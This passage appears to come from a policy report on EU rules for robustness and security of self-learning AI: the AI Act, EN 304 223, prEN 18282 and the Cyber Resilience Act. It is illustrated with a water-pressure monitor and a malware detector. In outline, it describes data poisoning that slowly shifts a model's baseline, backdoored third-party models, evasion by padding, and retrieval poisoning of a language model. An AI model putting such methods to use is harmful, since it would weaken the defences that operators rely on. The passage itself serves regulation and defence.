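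The same paragraph requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The monitor could easily have one. If it learns each week from every reading that didn't set off an alarm, a slow leak that it misses becomes part of the next week's "normal" and gets even harder to detect. Staff could break the loop by checking a random sample of the alarm-free readings before the monitor learns from them.

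A model that no longer learns can have feedback loops too. If the utility lowers the pressure wherever the monitor raises many alarms, future readings will differ from the training data. Paragraph 4 mentions only systems that continue to learn. But Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of other high-risk systems may still have to address such loops, because paragraph 1 requires consistent performance from every high-risk system.

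Paragraph 5 covers attacks. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which the Act describes as tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
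- attacks on confidentiality;
- "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues find unclear and would limit to flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific weakness.

For the pressure monitor, the worst of these is probably data poisoning. Someone who controls a few sensors could report slightly larger pressure swings each week until the system accepts them as normal, much as the attackers did in the simulations on the Abilene network. Paragraph 5 doesn't require adversarial training or any other particular method, which is sensible given how unreliable adversarial training was in the malware experiments. But it also doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get or how often they may succeed, so two providers could run very different tests and both claim to comply.

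### How the Act separates accidents from attacks

Machine-learning researchers commonly use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidental and hostile disturbances. Nolte and colleagues show that the Act's robustness requirement concerns unintentional causes, while its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attacks. The Act therefore treats resistance to adversarial examples, which researchers call adversarial robustness, as a matter of cybersecurity.

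This division dates from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which moved resilience to attack from robustness to cybersecurity. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had put it under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI still listed it under robustness and accuracy. The division doesn't fit well with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. This mismatch matters because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof that an AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers them.

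The two duties also differ in strength. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted a higher standard for problems mostly within the provider's control. In practice, accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart. If a sensor reports 0.3 bar too much, the monitor has to cope with the wrong reading whether the cause is corrosion or an intruder, and the utility may need weeks to find out which it is.

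As with malware, though, testing with random faults doesn't replace testing with deliberate ones. If the European standards separate robustness from cybersecurity, as the Act does, a product could meet the robustness standard without anyone having tested it against deliberate attacks. Buyers would also need to ask about the cybersecurity standard.

Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment to decide which weaknesses are specific to AI. It imagines replacing the AI model with fixed rules written by people and asks whether the weakness would disappear. A stolen engineer's password would still be a problem, but an intruder could no longer slowly shift what the monitor has learned as normal, because fixed rules don't learn. The test is simple enough for an assessor to use, although the provider has to protect the system against both kinds of weakness.

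Article 15 requires organisational as well as technical measures against accidents, but it mentions only technical solutions against attacks. This omission is strange for systems that keep learning, because much of the protection against poisoning depends on people, such as those who approve new training data or decide to return to an older version. Nolte and colleagues point out that the organisations using the system, which the Act calls deployers, must still take organisational measures to follow the system's instructions.

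### From assessment to monitoring

Before selling the pressure monitor, the company must carry out a conformity assessment. Article 43 requires it to use internal control, as it does for most systems in Annex III, including those for infrastructure. Under this procedure, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the product conforms and adds the CE mark, without involving a notified body. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

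Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body. The provider can choose internal control instead if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. If neither exists, the provider must use a notified body. If standards are late, more biometric systems will therefore need outside assessment, but the pressure monitor will not.

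AI in a regulated product goes through the conformity assessment procedure set out in the law for that product. Jacobs and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this takes too little account of risks specific to AI. Under this arrangement, whether a third party examines a learning system can depend on the rules for the product rather than on how the system learns.

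Only notified bodies issue certificates, so the pressure monitor won't have one. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for a system in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can extend it after a new assessment. A biometric system that updated itself every week could go through 208 versions on one four-year certificate. Notified bodies audit the provider's quality management during that time, but the system's test results may stop being valid before the certificate expires.

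Article 72 therefore matters more for the monitor than any certificate. It requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and to check whether the system still complies. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. For the pressure monitor, the plan could require repair crews to report every confirmed burst, so that the company can calculate how many the system caught. Small leaks would need a separate search, because repair crews don't visit leaks that haven't been noticed.

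Article 72's monitoring is weaker than the Oxford proposal's because it doesn't require a clone, round-the-clock comparison or an alarm threshold. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template to give providers more flexibility. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish both, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

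### Planned learning and substantial modification

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. Requiring a new assessment for every update would make self-learning systems impractical to sell, so Article 43(4) exempts changes to such a system and its performance if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that these changes must also have been assessed at that time.

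For the pressure monitor, the documentation might contain this plan:

1. Each week, the system adjusts the pressure drop that triggers an alarm in each district, using only readings from the utility's own sensors.
2. The trigger starts at 0.5 bar and must stay between 0.45 and 0.55 bar.
3. Before an update goes live, it must catch at least 95% of 400 recorded bursts and raise no more than two false alarms a week in each district.
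4. If it fails, the previous version stays in use and an engineer investigates.

Suppose a new housing estate makes evening pressure less steady. Over three weeks, the system raises the trigger in that district from 0.5 to 0.53 bar. The updated version catches 388 of the 400 bursts, or 97%, and gives one false alarm a week. This change stays within the limits that the company set and assessed, so it is not a substantial modification and the company does not need a new assessment.

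Now suppose the company replaces the statistical model with a neural network that also uses weather data, and the new version catches 98% of the bursts. The new version is better, but the plan covered only adjustments to the trigger. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, so the company should treat the replacement as a substantial modification and repeat the assessment. It should do the same if it keeps the old model but lets it close valves without human approval, because that changes the system's purpose. In both cases the company would again carry out the assessment itself.

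The Act doesn't specify how narrow the plan must be. "The model will learn from new data" is unlikely to be enough, because the provider must also determine changes in performance in advance. A more detailed plan can still be too loose. If the company had limited each week's change in the trigger to 2% of the previous week's value, the trigger could grow by a factor of 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, in a year. A monitor that began by reporting drops of 0.5 bar could then ignore anything below about 1.4 bar, even though every change had followed the plan. Fixed limits and a fixed set of recorded bursts prevent this, but they also restrict how far the system can adapt to real changes in the network.

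Article 43(4) only removes the need for a new assessment. If an attacker uses poisoned readings to push the trigger from 0.5 to 0.55 bar, the change stays within the plan, but Article 15 still requires the provider to protect the system against poisoning. A good plan limits the damage an attacker can do without setting off a new assessment.

The exemption covers only systems that continue to learn in use, which Recital 128 describes as adapting automatically. For many detectors, the company instead retrains the system in its laboratory and ships a new version each month. The general definition of a substantial modification may also exempt these updates if the provider planned them in the initial assessment. Under internal control, the provider makes the first decision about whether an update was part of the plan, and it has an interest in deciding that it was.

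*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes AI systems have fairly stable risks after release. The paper focuses on AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks largely on their own. Lawmakers did consider change in Article 43(4), but the provider has to be able to describe the change beforehand. That is realistic for a pressure trigger, but much less so for an agent that can take on new tools and tasks.

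### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in producing standards and in appointing national authorities. Article 15 therefore doesn't yet bind any provider, and there is no record of how authorities apply it.

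The official version of this regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is dated 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. That must be a mistake, because the Parliament adopted its position only on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and Gardhouse and colleagues date the Council's final approval to 29 June.

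The standards have missed several deadlines. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the usual formal vote and go straight to publication. Without that vote, national standards bodies lose their last chance to reject a text after it has been revised in response to comments.

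A year later, the Parliament's research service counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, including prEN 18229-2, the part of the planned framework for trustworthy AI that covers accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. Providers of high-risk systems therefore still have no harmonised standard that specifies how to measure robustness or how much is enough.

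In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more transparency. There is a good case for this, because the presumption of conformity in effect lets the people who write a harmonised standard decide what "appropriate" robustness means. Tamponi and colleagues also note that copyright restricts access to standards, so outside researchers can't easily check the definitions and tests.

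The delay also means that a company that lawfully sells one unit of the pressure monitor before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption gives companies a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them, even if a new design would resist attacks better. The regulation doesn't specify whether what a self-learning system learns after release can count as a change of design.

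### General standards or one for each sector

Even if the standards had been ready on time, they might not have given the water company a number. European bodies are writing mainly horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that such standards can work for robustness, because the relevant disturbances and the acceptable losses depend on the use, the data and the model. They expect general standards to leave so much open that a company could comply superficially by choosing tests its product passes.

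The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, argues for general standards, with a small number of requirements for all sectors and special provisions only where strictly necessary. A few documents are easier to write and maintain than dozens, and a company that sells to both hospitals and water utilities would have only one set of rules to learn. The Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to guide the choice of tests in a particular case. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be both that general and that prescriptive. They point out that the Commission's own request to CEN and CENELEC allows specifications for particular sectors and calls for verifiable requirements, test procedures and a range of technical options.

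The proposal keeps the general standards for shared principles and vocabulary and adds sector-specific standards and a living repository of methods. Each sector's standard would list likely disturbances, their causes, the lifecycle stage at which they arise, and possible remedies. For water utilities, the disturbances might include ageing sensors, droughts, new housing and falsified readings. The European standards bodies would maintain the repository, which would collect recommended tests, measures and benchmarks, along with their known limits. Providers could propose new methods and report how existing ones had worked for them. The repository would also point to suitable regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the Act requires member states to set up.

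A repository would be especially useful for attacks, because attackers find new methods faster than committees revise standards. A new way of altering malware, like those in McFadden and colleagues' experiments, could be added within weeks. But the repository's contents would only be informative, so a company that ignored the new attack and followed the old standard would keep its presumption of conformity. Providers might also recommend tests that make their own products look good, and attackers could read a public repository. The standards bodies would need independent experts to check the entries, and would probably have to withhold some attacks.

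The delays are the strongest objection to sector standards. Committees that have taken more than three years over the general standards would struggle to write a full set for every use in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus is a small step towards sector standards, since it requires the Commission to request standards that help companies meet the AI Act and existing product law together. That should help makers of medical devices, but not the makers of the pressure monitor, which is high-risk because of its use.

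A short annex to the general standard may be more realistic than a separate standard for each sector. An annex for water utilities could list the faults and attacks to test, explain how to collect the recorded bursts, and set a minimum detection rate.

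## Security standards for AI that follow the lifecycle, EN 304 223 and prEN 18282

Two European documents go into more detail than Article 15 of the AI Act about protecting AI systems from attack. EN 304 223, published by ETSI in December 2025, is a finished standard for AI systems in general. prEN 18282 is a draft that CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support the AI Act. The ETSI standard requires a company that retrains a malware detector to check its new training data and record where public data came from. But it sets no limit on how much disguised malware the new version may miss, and most of its provisions on testing, updates and monitoring are recommendations.

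### A British code that became a European standard

Much of EN 304 223 comes from Britain. The standard builds on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security, which went through a consultation in 2024, and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK. ETSI first issued the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, which needs less approval than a European standard. The British government now plans to align its code with the standard.

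ETSI's standard is voluntary. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports, which suggests that it isn't a harmonised standard and creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still conform.

### Five phases, thirteen principles and 72 provisions

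The standard assigns its provisions to different groups. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it, and data custodians control the data it depends on. For the malware detector, the security company is the developer, and a bank that installs the product is an operator. The security company is probably an operator too, because it maintains the detector. The two companies therefore need a contract that specifies which of them carries out each of the operator's duties.

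The thirteen principles contain 72 provisions, the same number ETSI (2025) gave when it announced the earlier specification. In the table, a provision counts as required if it contains at least one "shall".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of AI threats | Developers, operators, custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
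| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Protection of assets | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Developers | 3 | 3 |
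| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | Not stated, but mostly operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 49 | 23 |

About two thirds of the provisions are requirements, but they are unevenly spread. Principles 9, 11 and 12, which matter most for a product that changes after sale, contain five requirements and nine recommendations. The provisions on the supply chain and on protecting data and models are much firmer, and companies can borrow from established practices in ordinary software security to meet them.

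### Models from other companies

Under principle 7, developers and operators must follow secure supply-chain processes. An operator may use a poorly documented or secured model, but it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the justification with users. The Oxford proposal is much stricter and would require in-house development.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies the provisions to four invented products. A fraud detector is the closest of these to a malware detector. Its vendor finds a model on a public sharing site that raises fewer false alarms than any alternative, but the model has no documentation and its developer can't supply more details. The vendor adopts it anyway, scans it for hidden code, tests it with adversarial attacks, tries it on low-risk cases first, and signs an agreement with former members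 of the model's development team to help with testing. These precautions are reasonable, but none would reliably reveal a backdoor if the testers didn't know the trigger.

Developers and operators must also rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. In the guide's example, a change in money-laundering law makes some previously normal payments suspicious, and a company uses its evaluation suite to look for drift. The company would have to relabel the suite first, because an unchanged model would get the same score on the old labels as it did before the law changed.

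Finally, operators must tell users before they update a model. The standard sets no notice period, but the guide suggests at least a month, with a preview users can test for at least as long. That may suit a bank that must adapt its procedures to a new fraud model, but it would be a mistake for a malware detector. Customers would receive each version at least a month after its training data was collected, and a criminal who obtained the preview would have a month to prepare files that evade it.

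### Testing without a pass mark

Principle 9 requires developers to carry out security assessments that test every model, application and system they release. Operators must test the system before deployment, with the developers' support. The remaining provisions recommend using independent testers with relevant skills, sharing the findings with operators, and checking that the model's outputs don't help users reverse-engineer it or gain unintended influence over it.

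Principle 9 requires a vendor to test its product but does not prevent it from releasing the product if the results are bad. For example, a vendor whose tests show that 60% of padded malware gets past its detector has still met the testing requirement.

The vendor might still break a provision under principle 2, which requires developers and operators to design and implement systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No known detector can meet this requirement if it is taken literally. ETSI's guide interprets it as a process in which the company models the threats, builds in standard security controls and links each control to a test of whether it works. For the fraud detector, the threats include poisoning, evasion and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its outputs. This is good engineering advice, but it doesn't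 help an assessor decide whether a detector that misses 5%, 20% or 60% of altered files "withstands" an attack.

The standard doesn't require or mention adversarial training. Leaving it out is defensible because the method has had uneven results against malware, but the standard doesn't set a level of robustness instead.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report, could make the testing requirement more precise. It sorts tests by how much the attacker knows and covers criteria for judging whether testing was adequate. The guide refers to this report, but EN 304 223 doesn't.

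### Which updates need a new test

Under principle 11, developers must provide security updates where possible, and operators must deliver them to users. Developers also need a plan for when no update is possible. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing and evaluation. This provision is the most directly relevant to retraining, but the standard doesn't define "major".

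A strict assessor could fill this gap with principle 9. If every retrained detector counts as a released model, the company must test each one, however small the change. A more lenient assessor could reply that this would make the recommendation on major updates pointless, so routine retraining can't require a new test. Both readings are plausible, but a company that retrains every week has reason to prefer the second because it requires less testing.

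A self-learning detector makes the problem worse because its changes accumulate. If each night's learning alters 0.1% of the verdicts, no single update looks major. But after 30 nights, up to 3% of the verdicts could differ from those of the last version the company tested. For a detector that handles a million events a day, that is up to 30,000 verdicts a day. To follow the recommendation in good faith, a company would have to compare each new version with the last one it tested rather than with the previous night's.

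The standard is firmer about training data. Developers, operators and data custodians must check and clean whatever data they can access, both when they design the model and when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. These checks are useful but not enough, since slow poisoning got past a similar check on the Abilene network. Finding that kind of damage requires testing the retrained model.

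Developers must also document how they obtained public training data and how they use it. The standard explains that companies are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends recording the exact source and time of collection. If researchers reported in June that criminals had poisoned uploads to a malware-sharing site during the first week of March, a company with these records could find the affected files and every version of its malware detector trained on them. Without the records, it might have to discard all its March data.

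### Logs that nobody has to read

Principle 12 requires only that operators log system and user actions. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they analyse the logs for signs of drift, poisoning and other unexpected behaviour. It also recommends that developers and operators monitor the model's internal states where this would help, and track its performance over time to catch both sudden and gradual changes.

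The standard has no equivalent of the Oxford proposal's clone system or its round-the-clock comparison, but other provisions serve some of the same purposes. Developers must release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that customers can check whether anyone has altered them. The standard also advises operators to make sure they can restore a known good state. For the fraud detector, ETSI's guide adds an alert for changes to the model's weights made outside the normal release process. This would expose an intruder who edited the model directly, but not one who poisoned the training data, because the resulting changes would arrive through the normal process.

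Another requirement protects cloud services better than installed products. Developers who offer a model to outside customers through an interface must apply controls against attacks that use the interface. The standard gives query rate limits as an example, which slow down an attacker who needs to submit many files. They don't help if the detector runs on the customer's computer, where anyone with a copy can test as many files as they like.

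### How an assessor would check conformity

Some of the 72 provisions are easy to check. An assessor can see whether the company has an inventory of its models, a published policy for reporting weaknesses and a log of system actions. It is much harder to decide whether a threat model is realistic or whether the testing was good enough.

According to EN 304 223, ETSI's companion specification TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*, provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. techUK described the specification as still in development shortly after the standard came out, and ETSI doesn't seem to have published it since.

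Without such guidance, two assessors could check the same detector against the same provision in very different ways. One might accept a signed statement that the company had tested version 4.3, and so learn nothing about the detector's robustness. The other might ask for the altered files, the number of attempts and the share that got through, and then repeat part of the test.

### From circumstances to measures in prEN 18282

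The CEN-CENELEC draft is narrower than the ETSI standard. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional ones, such as weak passwords and unprotected servers, to other standards. CEN and CENELEC wrote it for high-risk systems under the AI Act, although providers of other systems can use it too. Since most malware detectors aren't high-risk, their makers would follow it by choice or because a customer insisted.

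EN 304 223 is free to download. National standards bodies sell CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, and the German body, DIN, charges at least €149.80 for it. The draft's free sample contains the table of contents, four guiding principles, the scope and many of the definitions. It shows how the draft is organised and which topics it covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

The core of the draft is a chain of five steps. Applied to the malware detector, it might look like this:

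1. Circumstances: the provider describes how the system operates and what needs protecting. The detector runs on a bank's laptops, and its maker retrains it every month with files from a public upload site.
2. Vulnerabilities: the provider looks for weaknesses specific to AI. Here, outside antivirus products supply the labels for the uploaded files, and their mistakes end up in the training data.
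3. Threats: the provider identifies what could exploit those weaknesses. A criminal group could upload hundreds of files built to teach the detector that one of its tools is harmless.
4. Risks: the provider combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss. If the attack worked, the group could use the tool against every customer until the next update.
5. Measures: the provider chooses protection to match. It might limit how many training files can come from a single uploader.

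The clauses on testing and documentation come after these steps. The headings also link vulnerabilities, threats and measures. This improves on a plain list of controls because an assessor should be able to trace any test back to the threat it addresses and spot any threat with no matching measure or test.

But every later step depends on the first, which the provider carries out itself. If a company writes that attackers can't see its detector's scores, it may rate evasion as unlikely and test for it lightly. Skylight's researchers got past Cylance by buying a copy of the product and studying its scores. An assessor who accepted the company's description would find the later steps consistent with it, even though the conclusion was wrong.

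### Five kinds of attack and five kinds of measure

The draft uses the five categories of Article 15: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Some of its definitions are wider than usual. CEN-CENELEC defines data poisoning to include tampering with data that a system retrieves during use, as well as with training data. Falsifying a document that a language model looks up could therefore count as data poisoning, even if the training data is untouched.

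Confidentiality attacks extract sensitive information about a model, its training data or its built-in instructions. For a malware detector, the main concern is that an attacker could reconstruct the model and use the copy to prepare files that evade the detector.

For each of five kinds of attack, the draft has separate sections on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, which makes 25 combinations. It defines detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, which can happen during training, deployment or operation. Control means limiting or managing the consequences over time. The examples below apply this scheme to the malware detector and are not from the draft.

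| Kind of measure | Data poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept files only from checked sources | Remove features that padding can change |
| Detect | Test each retrained version on a fixed set of known malware | Flag files with unusually large unused sections |
| Respond | Stop the release of the new version | Block the disguised file with a signature |
| Resolve | Delete the poisoned files and retrain | Change the model so that the trick no longer works |
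| Control | Cap the share of training files from any one source | Keep other layers of defence running |

The distinction between responding and resolving is useful for products like Cylance's. A signature for the published files could have stopped those copies within hours, but the company would still have needed to change the model to fix the underlying weakness. A vendor with only an emergency procedure could easily mistake the response for a resolution.

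The draft also has a section on threats to generative models. Its scope includes organisational measures, which goes beyond Article 15's wording on attacks, but the annex on organisational controls contains only recommendations.

### Tests, acceptance criteria and permitted alternatives

The draft's clause on testing covers several matters that EN 304 223 leaves vague. It has separate sections on resistance to poisoning and on lifecycle triggers, which are the events that call for testing. The part on adversarial testing covers choosing relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and making assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Those assumptions deserve their own heading, because Bostani and colleagues showed that a detector can resist an attacker with full knowledge and still fail against one with none.

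The clause ends with a section on acceptance criteria. According to CEN-CENELEC's description of the scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. Such criteria need not be numerical. For example, an assessor can confirm that people outside the development team attacked the model without learning how many of their attacks succeeded. The section is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for medical scanners, water systems and job-application software.

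The third of the four guiding principles also lets providers use an alternative measure where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as they can justify this in the technical documentation. Some such rule is necessary because a company with a monotonic detector, for example, might not need adversarial training to resist padding.

However, a company could use the same principle to avoid a technique just because it is expensive. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so the people who write the justification also decide whether it is good enough. A justification would be more useful if it included a test of the alternative against the same attacks, because an outsider could then check the result without judging how hard the original technique would have been to adopt.

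DIN published the CEN-CENELEC draft on 15 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July. The result of the enquiry doesn't appear to be public. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website on standards and quality, lists the draft as under development.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version, and work on that version is to begin immediately after publication. If an expert pointed out in July that the acceptance criteria were too weak, companies might therefore follow those criteria for years, with a presumption of conformity, before the correction was published.

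### The malware detector after retraining

Suppose the security company retrains its detector in April on 50,000 new files, 20,000 of them from a public upload site. The code and the features stay the same. The table shows what the ETSI standard specifies about the new version and where the draft covers the same points.

| Question | EN 304 223 | Related part of prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company check the new files? | Yes, by methods it chooses | Data poisoning |
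| Must it record where the public files came from? | Yes, with exact source and time recommended | No separate heading |
| Must it test the new version? | Recommended for major updates, arguably required for every release | Lifecycle triggers |
| Who should carry out the test? | Independent testers recommended | No separate heading |
| What should testers assume the attacker knows? | The company decides | Attacker knowledge assumptions |
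| How many altered files may get through? | The company decides | Acceptance criteria |
| Must anyone watch the results after release? | Only logging is required | Detection measures for each kind of attack |

Suppose the company does test both versions and finds that retraining raised recall on ordinary new malware from 88% to 94%, but also raised the share of altered malware that gets through from 3% to 20%. McFadden and colleagues saw similar losses of robustness after ordinary retraining. Should the company release the new version?

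It depends on how much malware is altered to fool the detector. If 500 of every 10,000 malicious files are, the old version misses 1,140 ordinary files and 15 altered ones, 1,155 in total. The new version misses 570 and 100, or 670, and is clearly better. If a is the altered share, the two versions miss equally many files when

0.12(1 − a) + 0.03a = 0.06(1 − a) + 0.20a,

which gives a ≈ 26%. Above that share, the old version is safer. The company can estimate today's share, but the estimate won't stay valid for long, because criminals who discover the weakness will produce more altered files. Files also differ in the harm they do, and an attacker who takes the trouble to disguise malware may be after a more valuable target.

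A company could meet every requirement on data and documentation in EN 304 223 whether it released the new version or held it back. The standard recommends sharing test findings with operators, which would at least let the bank make its own decision. Because this isn't required, the bank may learn that an update is coming without learning that the detector has become easier to evade.

### Flexible requirements or numerical thresholds

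There are good reasons to leave such decisions to the provider. EN 304 223 applies to chatbots and fraud detectors, and to large companies and small teams, so no single limit on successful attacks would make sense for all of them. ETSI's guide even marks some measures as not applicable to some products. A limit that was demanding when the committee chose it could be trivial two years later, or out of reach after someone invented a new attack. Companies would also tend to optimise for the official test, much as they could train a detector on a known list of attacks. Operators also face different costs, and the standard lets them weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. Without that flexibility, a small firm might have no detector.

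One argument for thresholds is that without them, customers can't use conformity to choose between products. Suppose two vendors test their detectors and document the results, and one detector lets through 3% of altered files while the other lets through 60%. Both could conform to a standard that only requires testing and documentation. Another argument is that a requirement to test has no effect on a release unless some result would stop it. If the provider chooses the pass mark after seeing the result, it can choose one that the detector has already met.

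Frequent retraining strengthens this argument. ETSI (2026), announcing another specification, TS 104 008, stated that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, helped write the specification, and its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes how the method translates legal requirements into measurable criteria. A person has to turn a word like "appropriate" into a measurement, such as whether more than 5% of a set of altered files got through, before a program can check it every night.

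A threshold also needs a sample size. If a detector lets through 16 of 400 altered files, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate for files altered in the same way could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, so the company hasn't shown that it is below 5%. With 64 failures in 1,600 files, the observed rate is still 4%, but the upper end of the range falls to about 5%. Either result applies only to the attack used to alter those files. If a committee set a 5% limit without specifying the attack and the number of files, vendors could meet it by choosing an easy test.

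For general standards like these two, requiring providers to declare the threshold in advance seems the better choice. Before testing, the provider would write down the threat model, the number of altered files and the highest failure rate it would accept. It would then have to hold back any version that failed and give customers the figures. A provider could still declare a weak target, but it would have to do so publicly, and a bank comparing two detectors would see the difference. This would preserve most of the flexibility that small companies need. It would not be enough for hospitals or water utilities with little choice of supplier, and in those cases a regulator would have a stronger case for setting the threshold itself.

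### The American and Chinese counterparts

NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile is voluntary guidance that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and it is organised by security outcome rather than by lifecycle stage. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. A bank choosing a malware detector could therefore also use the profile to plan how its staff should rely on the product, which prEN 18282 does not cover. Like the ETSI standard, the profile is more useful for organising security work than for deciding whether a particular model passes.

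China's GB/T 42888-2023, a recommended national standard, sets out security requirements for machine-learning algorithms together with methods and a procedure for assessing them. ETSI put its requirements in EN 304 223 and its assessment guidance in TS 104 216, so European companies received the requirements first.

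## European certification of security products that are updated after sale

Most malware detectors aren't high-risk under the AI Act, and EN 304 223 is voluntary. But from December 2027, companies that sell antivirus software, intrusion detectors or firewalls in the EU must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, whether or not the products use AI. They can also apply for a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Under that Act's first scheme, EUCC, laboratories examine products against the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. Both regimes allow updates, but they are better suited to occasional code fixes than to a model that changes every day. Neither specifically requires testing with adversarial examples.

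### Which products need an outside assessment

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It sets stricter procedures for two classes of "important" products. Class I includes software that searches for, removes or quarantines malicious software, and systems that collect and analyse security logs. Class II includes firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems.

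The maker of a class I product can assess it without outside help only if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications from the Commission, or a suitable European certification scheme. Class II products always need an outside assessment, which can take three forms:

- In a type examination, a notified body studies the documentation, tests specimens and issues a certificate for that type of product.
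- Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the maker's system for designing, testing and maintaining its products.
- A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can replace both, if the Commission has accepted the scheme for this purpose.

A product's core functionality determines its class, so an office program that includes a firewall isn't a class II product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that authorities can infer the core functionality from promotional material and technical documents. A company might therefore avoid a compulsory outside assessment by advertising its detector as antivirus software rather than intrusion detection, if its technical documents support that description.

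If an installed detector needs its maker's servers to score suspicious files, the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the model on those servers. But according to Orrick, software that customers only use remotely usually falls outside the Act. The same model could therefore be covered in one product but not in another.

### The standards of 2026

Antivirus makers will probably need an outside assessment too, until the Commission cites suitable harmonised standards in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November 2026 as the first standard's publication date. That standard sets out general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and the product-specific ones will contain the detailed requirements.

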